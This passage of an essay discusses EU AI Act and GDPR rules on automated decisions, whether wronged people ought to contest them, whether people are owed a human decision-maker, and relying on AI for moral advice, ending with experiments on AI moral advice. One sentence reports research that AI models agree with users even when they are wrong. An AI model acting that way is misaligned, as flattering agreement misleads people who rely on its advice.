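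Even if she won that argument, the amended Article 111 could still prevent her from using the right. According to the text published in the Official Journal of the European Union, if a high-risk system was in use before the postponed rules begin, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A woman whom an employer rejects today using an ordinary recruitment system therefore probably cannot enforce Article 86, although it is formally in effect. A court might read the provisions more generously, since it is odd for a right to begin when almost nobody can use it.

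### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The postponement was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed on November 19, 2025. Another part, which would amend the GDPR, has moved more slowly. PPC Land still described it as a proposal in August 2026, and Mills & Reeve still treated the existing Article 22 as the law in November. The European Parliament and the member states in the Council have to agree on a text before the GDPR changes.

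Article 22 would list the conditions under which an organisation may make significant decisions by automated means alone, instead of being worded as an individual right. The current three conditions (contract, law and consent) would stay, as would the safeguards, including the right to contest. The new wording may matter less than it seems, because the Court of Justice already reads the article as a prohibition.

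The change to the contract exception is more substantial. Regulators have read "necessary" strictly, so a company can't easily claim that a contract requires an automated decision if a person could have made it. Under the proposal, the fact that a person could have made the decision would no longer count against the company. The Commission argues that this makes the law more certain. It has a point, because a person could in principle make almost any decision about a loan or an account, so on the strictest reading the exception would cover almost nothing. The objection is that companies could then call automation necessary just because it is cheaper.

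According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the new text. That may be right, but Uber would still have had to show that deactivating drivers was necessary for its contracts with them and that the drivers could contest the result. The finding that Uber had not properly informed them would probably also have stood.

The proposed limit on access rights could do more harm to people who want to contest a decision. Anyone can now ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them without giving a reason. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could get a free copy of their dental records even if they wanted it to sue the dentist. The Commission would let organisations refuse a request, or charge for it, when someone abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The limit is aimed at people who make requests hoping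 to be refused, so that they can claim compensation. Some people do this, and answering requests takes staff time.

The privacy group noyb objected that the wording would apply much more widely. If an employee in a dispute about unpaid hours asked for the record of when she worked, her employer could call the request abusive because she wanted the data for a pay claim. The Uber case suggests that this worry is realistic. According to Sterling, PersonalData.io's help in seeking drivers' data eventually led to the Dutch investigation. A company in Uber's position could argue that the drivers wanted the data for a dispute about work, and a driver who cannot obtain the record of what she supposedly did would struggle to contest the decision.

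### Self-respect as a reason to contest

All these laws allow people to contest a wrong decision, but none requires it. Suppose the company restores Samira's account after three days without comment. She has lost 300 euros, and an appeal would take her two evenings. Her own interests hardly settle whether she should appeal, so any duty to do so must come from something else.

One possible source of a duty to contest is self-respect. In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), the philosopher Thomas Hill argued that people can wrong themselves by failing to understand or properly value their own moral rights. One of his characters, the Self-Deprecator, lets others treat him badly because he thinks he has lost any claim to better treatment through his own failings. Hill takes from Kant the idea that respecting morality includes respecting the rights it gives oneself. A driver who assumes that the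 computer must be right about her, or that somebody with her ratings has no right to complain, would be making the Self-Deprecator's mistake.

This argument doesn't establish a duty to appeal, because Hill is criticizing an attitude. Samira may know that the company has wronged her and still decide, without being servile, that two evenings with her children are worth more than 300 euros. Hill's argument is an objection to accepting a decision in the sense of believing that one has no claim to complain, but not in the sense of putting up with the result.

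Bernard Boxill's *Self-Respect and Protest* (1976) gives a reason to go further. It takes up an old disagreement among black Americans between Booker T. Washington, who advised patience and self-improvement, and W. E. B. Du Bois, who thought people had to protest against the wrongs done to them. Boxill argued that people with self-respect also want to know that they have it. Someone who always keeps quiet may tell himself he is only being prudent, but after years of acting as if he had no rights, he can no longer be sure. Open protest gives him evidence of his self-respect, even when it cannot change anything. This would give Samira a reason to appeal even if she expected to lose.

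The strength of this reason depends on the pattern of her life. One unchallenged suspension is poor evidence that she lacks self-respect, but ten years of never objecting to anything would be better evidence. Some appeal forms leave room only for an apology and a promise to do better, so an appeal isn't always a protest, and a driver who fills in such a form may feel more humiliated than if she had kept quiet. She could affirm her rights in other ways, such as telling other drivers what happened, joining a union or leaving the platform.

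Carol Hay has argued that people have an obligation to themselves to resist their own oppression. She treats it as what Kant called an imperfect duty, which leaves people some freedom over when and how to fulfil it. In some circumstances, she thinks, it may require only recognising that something is wrong. A duty of this kind is much easier to defend than a duty to contest every bad decision. It also means that a company or agency can't infer anything about a person's self-respect from her not appealing.

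### Other people who face the same error

The other argument for a duty to contest is that an appeal may expose a mistake before it harms more people. A human official who misjudges one case may judge the next one correctly, but software with a faulty rule will repeat the error whenever the same facts come up.

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year with an AI system, and 5,000 of them (5%) wrongly disadvantage the person concerned. If one in ten of these people appeals, and all the appeals succeed, the agency learns of 500 errors. An official who judged the system by successful appeals would estimate its error rate at 0.5%, a tenth of the real rate.

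If 2% of the other 95,000 people, who received correct decisions, also appeal and lose, the agency gets 2,400 appeals in all and rejects 79% of them. The same official might now conclude that most complaints are unfounded, even though 4,500 wronged people never appealed.

Appeals can also draw attention to the wrong problem. Suppose 4,000 of the errors come from misread medical forms, and only 5% of the people affected appeal because most of them are ill. That gives 200 successful appeals. The other 1,000 errors come from faulty tax records and affect people with accountants, 30% of whom appeal, which gives 300. An agency that started with the most common cause of successful appeals would fix the tax records first, although the misread medical forms harm four times as many people.

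A person who appeals gives the agency information it would otherwise lack. If only she knows about the error and reporting it is easy, she plausibly ought to report it, just as someone who finds a broken step in a public stairway ought to tell the caretaker.

Her appeal adds more when the error is rare. Suppose a fault affects only five people, each with a one-in-ten chance of appealing, independently of the others. There is a 59% chance that none of them will appeal, so one more person willing to appeal could be the only one who does. If the fault affects 400 people, about 40 will appeal anyway, and one more appeal adds very little. If the fault continues, it is probably because nobody at the agency has compared the 40 cases. The argument is therefore strongest for rare errors, but their victims have the least reason to suspect that anyone else is affected.

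### The burden on victims

Many people will find it perverse to tell someone wronged by an institution that she now has a duty to contest its decision. The institution made the mistake, but she would have to spend her time and risk disappointment to correct it. The burden would also fall unevenly, since an ill claimant with a misread medical form would find an appeal harder than a taxpayer who can ask her accountant to write a letter.

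The agency could also find most of this out without her. If it picked 1,000 of its decisions at random and had people recheck them carefully, it would find about 50 errors and could estimate its error rate to within roughly one and a half percentage points. About 40 of the 50 would be misread medical forms, so the agency would see that this was the bigger problem. Rechecking costs money, but the agency chose to use the system and ought to pay for the checks. Random checks are less good at finding rare faults. A fault that affects five people in 100,000 has only about a 5% chance of showing up in such a sample, so the agency depends on somebody speaking up about those errors.

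This suggests a modest duty. A wronged person ought to report an error when it probably affects others, when she knows something the institution is unlikely to discover, and when reporting it would burden her little. She need not pursue the case to the end, and she can pass it to someone better placed, as the French drivers did when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on their behalf. If the only way to report the error is a long appeal that puts her income at risk, she may leave it unreported.

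Any duty she has to contest the decision is to the people who may suffer the same error, not to the institution. They might fairly be disappointed that she kept quiet. The agency must not treat her silence as agreement, as some Arkansas officials wanted to do with recipients who had not appealed against the cerebral palsy error. When it discovers a fault through someone else's appeal, it should look for everyone affected and correct their cases too, without waiting for them to ask.

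## Whether people are owed a decision by a human being

Suppose a driver who cheated his passengers appeals against his suspension, and a second AI system hears the appeal. It examines his evidence, rightly rejects it and explains why in terms he can understand. Could he still complain that no human being made the decision?

Many governments have endorsed some right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States among them, and distinguishes three forms of the right. A person might be able to have a human review an AI decision, to opt out and have a human decide instead, or to rely on a law that bars AI from certain decisions altogether. Article 22 of the GDPR is one legal version of the right. If the only reasons for such a right were that AI systems make mistakes, discriminate or can't explain their decisions,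 it would lapse once they no longer had those faults.

A decision can wrong someone without leaving him worse off. In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) discuss Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after reading a report that included a score from the risk assessment tool COMPAS. Loomis plausibly got the same sentence he would have got without the score, and because he is white, the tool's apparent bias against black defendants did not hurt him. Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that the court still wronged him, because he could not understand how the tool had assessed him or use that understanding to make his case. But a human judge did sentence Loomis, and a good explanation of the score would have answered this complaint. The driver has already had an explanation, so he needs a different argument to show that he is owed a human decision.

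### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, offers one. It is meant to hold even when human experts would agree with the machine:

1. Some decisions affect a person's most basic interests, especially life and liberty, and fall to someone who already has duties to her, as a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient.
2. Others owe her recognition respect.
3. In these decisions, recognition respect requires someone to bear the moral weight of deciding.
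4. Only a self-conscious moral agent who shares human vulnerability can bear it.
5. AI systems are not agents of this kind.
6. So a person whose case an AI system decides does not get the respect others owe her, even if the decision is correct.
7. So in at least some of these cases she has a right to a human decision.

Susienka takes the idea of recognition respect from Stephen Darwall's *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977). People can claim this respect simply because they are human moral agents. Nobody has to earn it, so a convicted murderer can claim as much of it as the judge. For Susienka, it involves seeing the other person and taking her seriously as a moral equal.

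To bear the moral weight of a criminal sentence, a judge has to make it her own judgment about the particular defendant, knowing what it will mean for his life. If she reads out a sentence that software has chosen, she has only reported it. This problem arises even when nothing has gone wrong, unlike the usual worry about responsibility gaps.

The third premise is the hardest to defend, because it concerns the decider's state of mind, which the defendant may never observe. Susienka writes that making a life-changing decision about someone "ought not leave us cold". It is fair to want this of judges. But suppose a judge who has sentenced thousands of people feels nothing, studies the case carefully and passes the right sentence. It is hard to believe that she has wronged the defendant. A more plausible version of the premise would require her to consider the case attentively and be willing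 to defend the sentence as her own, whatever she feels.

On that version, shared vulnerability matters less, though it may still help, since someone who could go to prison herself has a better idea of what she is imposing. Susienka also argues that even an AI system that could bear the weight would lack the relationships that give people their duties to one another.

Susienka also objects that AI systems judge people by statistics about others who share, for example, their postcode. This is a less convincing reason to prefer humans, because a judge who predicts whether a defendant will return to court also generalises from the defendants she happens to remember.

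### Duties of consideration

A judge who decides bail by flipping a coin wrongs the defendant, even if she openly tells him how she did it. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, say that she has failed to show him due consideration, which means using a procedure that responds properly to his moral claims on how she decides. They distinguish several duties of consideration:

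- Duties of evidential consideration govern how a decision-maker finds out the facts about someone.
- Duties of practical consideration govern how she decides what to do, given those facts. An employer who has promised a job to one employee, for instance, must give the promise some weight.
- Duties of agential consideration require a full moral agent to do the deciding, in good faith and with as much care as the stakes call for.

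These duties include some concern for accuracy. A court that used random risk scores when good ones were available would wrong the people it detained. But a procedure's accuracy is a matter of how it performs over many cases, whereas a decision-maker owes consideration to each person. Grant and colleagues imagine a man with a long criminal record whose neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his crimes and that surgeons have removed it. A risk tool that can't use this testimony rates him as dangerous. Suppose the tool is right about 950 defendants in 1,000, and five of the other 50 have evidence like his. Reading their evidence would raise the court's accuracy only from 95% to 95.5%, but a court that ignored it would treat those five people unfairly.

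Consideration can require a decision-maker to be less accurate. Grant and colleagues argue that an employer must set aside an applicant's race even if it would help predict how well he would do the job.

None of this so far requires a human decision-maker, since a machine could in principle find the facts properly and apply acceptable rules to them. Grant and colleagues concede that people also rely on evidence they ought to ignore, and suggest that a simple statistical model, whose rules anyone can inspect, will often be the best way to find facts. Their objection that predictive tools respond only to a narrow range of evidence is also weaker now that language models can read documents such as a neurologist's letter.

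Only the duty of agential consideration requires a person, and Grant and colleagues support it with a thought experiment. Computer scientists learn to build a model of any juror that perfectly predicts her vote, using the same rules of reasoning she would. Courts select jurors in the usual way, then send them home and use the models' verdicts instead. The verdicts are the same as the jurors' would have been, yet Grant and colleagues think something is wrong. Human jurors who convict a man take responsibility for his punishment on behalf of the community, and in doing so treat him as a fellow member of it, which nobody does when the models decide.

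Not everyone will share that intuition, and those who do may have other reasons for it. It is hard to imagine a perfect model without doubting that it is perfect, and some people may be thinking of the legal right to a jury that defendants have in some countries. Still, the example separates the value of a human decision from the value of a correct one.

### A right to a better decision

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines the main grounds for such a right and rejects all of them, although Susienka names Huq, a legal scholar, as an advocate of the right. People choose the goals and data of every AI system, so its output always depends on some human judgment. A meaningful right must therefore require a person to judge the case after the system has assessed someone. Huq focuses mainly on decisions that states make in large numbers with plenty of past data, such as those on benefits,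 bail and sentencing, which leaves out many questions that now go to trial.

For decisions of this kind, Huq thinks that machines often make fewer errors than people, and that adding a person can make the results worse. He cites studies in which probation officers made risk scores less accurate by overriding them. He also points to the American federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. Huq admits that these differences don't prove the sentences were worse, but some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

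People may want to speak to whoever decides their case even if it won't change the result. Huq replies that facing a human can be humiliating. In a busy court or welfare office, a powerful stranger goes through a person's failings and ranks her in minutes, and may have taken a dislike to her. An impersonal machine might spare her this. He suspects that the wish for a human is partly a habit that the next generation will not share. But he is not sure he can fully answer the view that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on letting them take part. Grant and colleagues hold a similar view about juries.

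The most awkward case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. One conscientious person investigated and found the error. Huq answers that a right to human review would also attract undeserving applicants, whom reviewers could not reliably tell from deserving ones. He also thinks a person's further reasons will rarely matter where the law fixes in advance which facts count. This second reply doesn't fit Taylor's case, because she needed the agency only to correct false information, not to consider anything new. Her case supports a right to have errors corrected, though another machine might be able to correct them.

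Huq partly concedes the case against statistical evidence, using an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. If a laptop screen is blue 90% of the time, a friend who sees that it is blue has a belief that depends on what the screen is showing, but someone who infers it from the 90% figure would believe it whatever the screen showed. Punishing people on evidence like the 90% figure deters nobody, because the evidence would be the same whether or not they had committed the crime. But machines can use witness statements and humans can use statistics, so this is an argument for better evidence rather than for a human judge.

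Huq proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. Cary Coglianese, another legal scholar, defends the proposal in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), arguing that people should get the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Coglianese notes that customers who have used eBay's automated system for settling disputes are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. He predicts that people may eventually demand a right to a machine decision.

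The eBay example shows that people don't always want a human to decide, but much less is at stake in a dispute over a refund than in a prison sentence. The main disagreement is about what makes a decision better. If a defendant should get consideration by another person, a decision without it is worse in that respect, however accurate it is. Huq and Coglianese give good reasons to doubt that human consideration matters for every decision, but they don't show that it never matters.

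### Whether dignity settles the question

Both sides appeal to dignity, which is one reason to be wary of the word. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, point out that the EU's AI Act uses the word six times without defining it, and that writers have used it to argue both for and against robots that care for old people. It has at least two meanings. Intrinsic dignity is a worth that every human being has and cannot lose, so no machine can take it away, though someone can be treated as if she lacked it. Status dignity depends on a person's role or conduct and can be lost, but a critic of AI who appeals to it has to say what the loss is. Rueda and colleagues think the word is often used as a slogan or in place of something more concrete, such as equality or autonomy.

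Susienka's argument holds up fairly well against this complaint. By "degrading" someone's dignity, Susienka means failing to take it seriously, and the argument can be restated without those terms by saying that a judge owes a defendant her attention and must take responsibility for the sentence. Other appeals to dignity need further argument. Lefley, in *AI in the Courtroom*, asks whether the European right to a fair trial includes a human judge, and argues that dignity includes protection from dehumanisation. But Rueda and colleagues note that "dehumanisation" can mean simply the loss of human presence, and in that sense calling a machine judge dehumanising only repeats that it isn't human.

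Susienka also thinks that people who hand over such decisions damage their own dignity, because they lose the ability and the habit of taking responsibility for their society. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, similarly worry about the standing of judges, which they tie to giving reasons. Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, argues that AI judging would make it harder for the law to help people see morally important things they had missed. These may be good reasons for a society to keep human judges, but they don't give a defendant a claim to one in his own case. Judges could, for example, keep their skills by hearing only some cases.

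### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

Suppose human judges are wrong about 100 of every 1,000 defendants when they decide whom to detain before trial, and a machine judge would be wrong about 50. Insisting on human judges would then lead to 50 more mistakes for every 1,000 defendants, including jailing people who pose no danger and releasing people who do.

Huq would choose the machine. Susienka accepts that a society might reasonably do the same, but thinks it should admit what it is giving up. Grant and colleagues also allow that other reasons can outweigh the duty of agential consideration. So even the defenders of human decisions don't claim that people should always have them.

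A court could reduce the number of extra mistakes that come with human decisions by letting the judge see the machine's output before she decides. Suppose she overrides it in 60 cases and is right in 20 of them. She corrects 20 mistakes and makes 40 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 70. Having a human decide now adds 20 mistakes instead of 50.

Whether a judge should decide bail despite making more errors than the machine depends on the question she is answering. If the question is only how likely a defendant is to flee, she adds little but errors. But someone also has to decide how much risk justifies locking up a person whom no court has convicted, and the machine's record of good predictions doesn't show that it would decide this well. Huq accepts that machine learning is the wrong method for moral questions. A legislature could set a general threshold in advance, but as Grant and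 colleagues observe, nobody can foresee every moral claim that a particular person might have.

### Unread signatures and lotteries

Suppose instead that the judge signs all 1,000 outputs without reading them. This might satisfy a law that requires a human to make the final decision, but Grant and colleagues see no meaningful difference between this arrangement and one with no human at all. It may be worse, because the defendant will wrongly believe that someone has thought about his case. (The judge may also end up taking the blame for a system she doesn't control.)

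Susienka doubts that human supervisors would override AI systems often. But a judge who studies every file and agrees with a good system 98% of the time has still considered every defendant. The test is whether she would have noticed a reason to disagree. By that test, a judge who has never used AI but gives each defendant two minutes may fail to provide what people want when they demand a human decision.

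A lottery is harder for Susienka to explain. When a country chooses its conscripts by lot, life and liberty are at stake and the citizens have duties to one another, but nobody decides that a particular man should go. If everyone eligible has an equally good claim to stay at home, a lottery seems a respectful way to choose, perhaps more respectful than having an official study each man's life and pick. The coin-flipping judge is different because some defendants are dangerous and others are not, so their claims are unequal.

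The lottery differs from a criminal conviction in that it passes no judgment on the conscript. A conviction condemns a man for what he did, in the name of his community, and it is hard to see how a community can condemn him if none of its members has considered whether he deserves it. One could also reply that the lawmakers bore the moral weight when they set up the lottery, but this reply is weaker because they could also bear it by setting up a machine judge.

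This suggests a narrower claim than Susienka's. The case for a human decision is strongest for criminal verdicts and punishments. It has some force for other decisions that blame someone, such as a dismissal for misconduct or the driver's suspension for fraud, where less is at stake. It is weak when a decision only estimates a risk or shares out something scarce.

Susienka would also include a patient refused life-saving treatment. She will probably care most about whether the refusal is right, but she can fairly expect a doctor who understands her situation to tell her and answer her questions. Tammy Dobbs could fairly expect someone with the power to change her care hours to consider anything important that the formula left out. She could not insist on this ground alone that a nurse should have set the hours in the first place.

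### Waiving the right

A woman whom officials have treated with contempt for years because of her ethnicity might prefer to have a machine decide her case. Huq's description of the hostile stranger fits her experience, and Susienka would let her choose the machine. If others owe her a human decision as a form of respect, she should be able to waive it, since it would be strange to force it on her.

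Her waiver of a human decision should count only if she had a decent alternative. If a human hearing takes two years and a machine decision is available today, nearly everyone will choose the machine, and an agency could let its human service decay until nobody asked for it. The officials still owe her fair treatment, so the agency can't treat her choice as settling her complaint about them. She also needs evidence that the machine is less prejudiced than the officials. Susienka reports that COMPAS produced more false alarms about black people than about white people.

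People other than the defendant have a stake in some of these decisions. Judges have duties to victims, as Susienka mentions, and a victim may want a person to hear what happened to her. The public also has an interest in having judges who keep thinking about the law. The defendant has no right to waive these interests on others' behalf. A sensible arrangement might keep human judges for the most serious crimes and let defendants choose in other cases.

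Letting defendants choose between a human judge and a machine would create a problem if human judges made more mistakes. An innocent defendant would have reason to prefer the more accurate machine, while a guilty one might prefer a human who was more likely to acquit him by mistake. Asking for a human judge could then look like a sign of guilt, and courts would have to forbid anyone from treating the request as evidence.

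## Leaving moral questions to an AI adviser

A judge who lets software choose a sentence hands over a decision about somebody else, but people also ask AI systems what they themselves ought to do. Suppose the woman who asked a chatbot about leaving her job now asks whether it would be wrong to leave halfway through a project, when her colleagues would have to finish her work. The chatbot answers that it would be wrong, and she stays only because it gave that answer. Many people would find her reliance on the chatbot troubling even if the answer were right, though few would object if she relied on a well-tested system to read an X-ray.

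### Moral testimony and moral understanding

Philosophers were debating whether people should rely on others for moral judgments before chatbots existed. They call it moral testimony when one person tells another that something is right or wrong. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers a woman who wonders whether eating meat is wrong. The woman can take a friend's word that animals suffer. But if she believes that eating them is wrong only because the friend says so, she seems to have skipped thinking through the reasons, which she should have done herself.

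It is hard to say what a person fails to do when she takes a friend's word on a moral question. If there were no moral truths for the friend to pass on, she would have no reason to make up her own mind either. Reliable moral judges may be hard to find, but Hills answers that the same doubt applies to the person's own judgment, and that the friend has to be right only about this one question.

Hills's own explanation is that someone who defers lacks moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. A person who understands why eating meat is wrong can:

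- follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong, and give one in her own words;
- work out from the reasons that it is wrong, and supply the reasons if she hears only the conclusion; and
- do the same for similar cases, such as wearing leather.

A friend can pass on a moral belief in one sentence, but these abilities take practice. Hills argues that a right act lacks moral worth without them, because an act has moral worth only when someone does it for the reasons that make it right. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the correct change out of duty with one who gives it out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

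Hills thinks deferring is usually less than ideal but not always wrong. The philosopher Karen Jones describes a man called Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. When women tell him that someone is sexist, he should believe them even if he can't see why. A blog reply to Hills, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), adds that a person who ignores reliable testimony doesn't necessarily understand any more than one who accepts it. This seems right, because if the woman using the chatbot closed it and tossed a coin instead, she would be no closer to understanding what she owes her colleagues.

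### Relying on a better judge

Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) denies that moral testimony poses any special problem. People ask for moral advice all the time, often for good reasons. An engaged couple, for example, might ask a friend whose judgment they trust whether it would be fair to ask the groom's richer parents to pay more towards the wedding. They would save money if the answer were yes, so they have reason to suspect their own view. The friend may also be better at recognising unfairness, much as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

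Hills would reply that the couple are taking advice, which means using the friend's opinion to guide their own thinking, rather than deferring. Sliwa rejects this distinction. If the couple distrust their own thinking because they want the money, more thinking may only help them talk themselves into asking for it.

Sliwa explains the troubling cases differently. Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving her is worth ruining an expensive suit. Sam's fault is that he doesn't already know the answer, but since he doesn't, he should ask. The problem for the woman who gives up meat on a friend's word is that thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, and another trustworthy friend might have told her the opposite. Similarly, when experts disagree about whether a Monet is genuine, its owner can't settle the question by picking one of them.

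Sliwa also answers the objection about moral worth by arguing that a person who asks a better judge because she wants to do the right thing is acting for a good reason. If Sam had relied on his own judgment while knowing that his friend's was better, he would have risked the child's life, even if he had happened to decide correctly.

One of Sliwa's examples limits this defence. Maria has no confidence in herself and lets her husband make all her moral decisions. Sliwa finds this very troubling and writes that Maria "seems to have given up as an agent". But Sliwa doesn't count this as testimony, because Maria has stopped deciding altogether, rather than learning something from her husband and then deciding for herself.

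Sliwa is more convincing about whether a person may ask for moral advice, and Hills about what the person still lacks afterward. The woman with the project may act rightly in relying on a better judge, but if a friend asks her for help with a similar choice next year, she will be able to offer only the verdict.

### Whether a machine can stand behind its advice

Sliwa's reasons for relying on a friend only partly apply to chatbots. A chatbot has no money at stake in the couple's wedding. But *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that AI models can agree with users even when the users are wrong, and an adviser that agrees with the couple will not correct their bias. Moral advisers also lack the kind of test record that can make a diagnostic system an epistemic authority, although Sliwa thinks sensible answers to related questions can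 be enough to justify trusting someone.

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that even a machine that gave excellent answers could not advise people as another person can. Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years in reduced health. Adam consults an app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would recommend, does as it suggests and sleeps soundly. Sparrow thinks this is a caricature of moral reasoning, although nobody objects when someone uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage or follows a mechanic's advice about a car.

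Sparrow's explanation, which draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, goes roughly like this:

1. A moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, who can't hand it to someone else as Brian can hand over his sums.
2. So the worth of moral advice depends partly on who gives it, including what they have lived through and how seriously they speak.
3. Advice has this kind of authority only if the adviser can stand behind it.
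4. Machines can't, because they lack lives that could show they understand what is at stake, and faces and bodies that could express it.
5. So advice from a machine is worth no more than advice from a book.

As Sparrow says, Adam remains responsible for his choice, but he would also be responsible if he had followed a wise aunt's advice. Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, asks whether a person who trusts moral testimony can ever pass on the blame, perhaps because she and the speaker acted together. Whatever the answer, Adam's responsibility doesn't show that he should have asked an aunt instead of an app, so the argument against machines has to rest on the claims about authority.

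Those claims are plausible for some advice. Suppose a friend tells Adam that she made the same choice about her own father and has always regretted treating it as arithmetic. Her experience is a large part of why he should listen. If a chatbot said the same about a father of its own, its words would be false. But a chatbot can tell Adam what people who faced this choice wrote afterwards, and those people do stand behind their words. The comparison with a book is less damaging than Sparrow intends, since a memoir can change how someone sees a decision.

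Sparrow also accepts that some moral advice, such as an explanation of how to compare likely consequences, has the same value whoever gives it. If the app pointed out that Zack had argued for always helping the greatest number but had often put his own family first, Adam could check this against what he knew of his father. The argument gives Adam no reason to ignore such a fact, though it does give him good reason not to treat the app's verdict like a wise friend's.

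### Verdicts and reasons

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) distinguish learning by deference from learning by "inspiration". Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, and she can believe him because she trusts him, or he can point at the window and she can see the rain for herself. In another example, Rahij jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her new paper. She knows he is joking, but the joke makes her think back over her analysis, and she finds a real mistake.

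Sonja checked the statistics herself, so she didn't need Rahij to be sincere or well informed. A user can learn from a chatbot in the same way, even if Sparrow is right that it can't stand behind what it says. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman that her colleagues may have planned their work around her, and that a longer notice period might solve the problem. She can check both claims. If it tells her only that leaving would be wrong, she has to trust it or ignore it.

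*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* makes a related distinction between testimony that people mainly defer to and cooperative testimony, which it argues can produce moral understanding. On this view, a conversation with a friend, or perhaps with a chatbot, could give someone the abilities that Hills thinks they can't get from a bare verdict.

But reasons aren't always safer than verdicts, because a user has to assess them with the judgment she already has. Whichever argument saves the engaged couple money will probably impress them most. Chatbots can also write fluent arguments for either side, so a user who receives one side's reasons may feel she has thought the matter through when she hasn't. Asking for the best case against the option she prefers would help.

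### Artificial moral advisers and moral skill

An artificial moral adviser is an AI system meant to improve people's moral judgment or conduct. According to Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, one could find out how a charity spends its money, show a user that she gives only to causes that happen to move her, or suggest looking at a problem in a way nobody had thought of. Professional players of the board game Go improved after seeing how AI systems played, and moral thinking might improve in a similar way.

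Under their stricter test, such a system improves its users only if it makes them more disposed to do what they ought to do for its own sake. A system that gives verdicts might lead a selfish man to give generously for years without changing his motives. If he lost access, he would go back to giving nothing.

He might even end up worse than before. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of moral deskilling, in which people lose moral skills because they no longer practise them. People who always navigate by satnav get worse at finding their way, though the time they save may be worth it. Landes and colleagues deny that a gain in some other skill could make up for losing the ability to judge morally, which they regard as valuable in itself. They favour "Socratic" advisers, which question users instead of telling them what to do.

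The size of the danger must depend on how people use these systems. Someone who consults a chatbot about two hard decisions a year still gets plenty of practice at moral judgment, since she deals with family, colleagues and strangers every day without it. She also has to notice that a situation raises a moral question before she can ask about it. The danger is greater for someone who has a chatbot write every difficult message she sends.

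A more general version of the worry is that AI could erode phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. Aristotle thought people acquire it by making many particular judgments, such as how much to give to whom, or how severely to punish someone. The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, to whom Yang responds in *Against Moral Deference*, think AI could erode phronesis even if the technology were perfect. If software decides who gets a job or a loan, managers stop practising that kind of judgment.

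An obvious objection is that a loan applicant shouldn't have to suffer a manager's mistakes so that the manager can become wise. Eisikovits and Feldman could reply that a society whose managers have lost their judgment won't notice when the software goes wrong, but that reply gives up the assumption that the software is perfect. If they keep that assumption, they have to say that wisdom is worth some unfairness to other people, which is much harder to accept about loans than about how a person spends her own money.

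Yang argues that artificial moral agents, which would make moral decisions instead of only advising, could help people develop practical wisdom if the right accountability structure were in place. Such a structure might require a manager to make her own decision about an applicant first, then compare it with the system's and explain any difference to a colleague. She would still practise making moral decisions, and the applicant would still benefit from the system. But this would take more of her time, and organisations often buy such systems to save time.

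### Experiments on AI moral advice

Whether people defer to AI moral advice or assess it is partly an empirical question. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in the UK using advice written by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer models have long since surpassed. In one of the everyday dilemmas, someone agrees to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

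In the first experiment, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. Some participants read only selfish advice and the others only altruistic advice. Half of the participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT, and half thought it came from a human with a doctorate in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as slightly more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100), but the supposed source made no detectable difference to how far they followed the advice.

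In the second experiment, 490 participants answered a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then answered the dilemma again after reading its advice. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be useless. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, this version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the useless version far lower (d = 3.44), but selfish advice on the test dilemma shifted their answers by about 18 points whichever version they had used.

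This result is awkward for Sliwa's defence of deference as well as for Hills's ideal. Sliwa defends relying on people we have reason to think are good judges, but these participants had just seen strong evidence that their adviser was a bad one. They may still have judged the test advice on its own merits, since it was much more sensible than the earlier advice.

The third experiment tested whether AdviceAI's reasons mattered. All 663 participants used the good version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish option. One group got good reasons, another got the recommendation with only a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and a third got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent being sold cheaply. The first two groups did not differ significantly, and together their average answer fell from 25 to 17 on a scale where 50 is the most altruistic. The third group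 moved about 7 points towards altruism.

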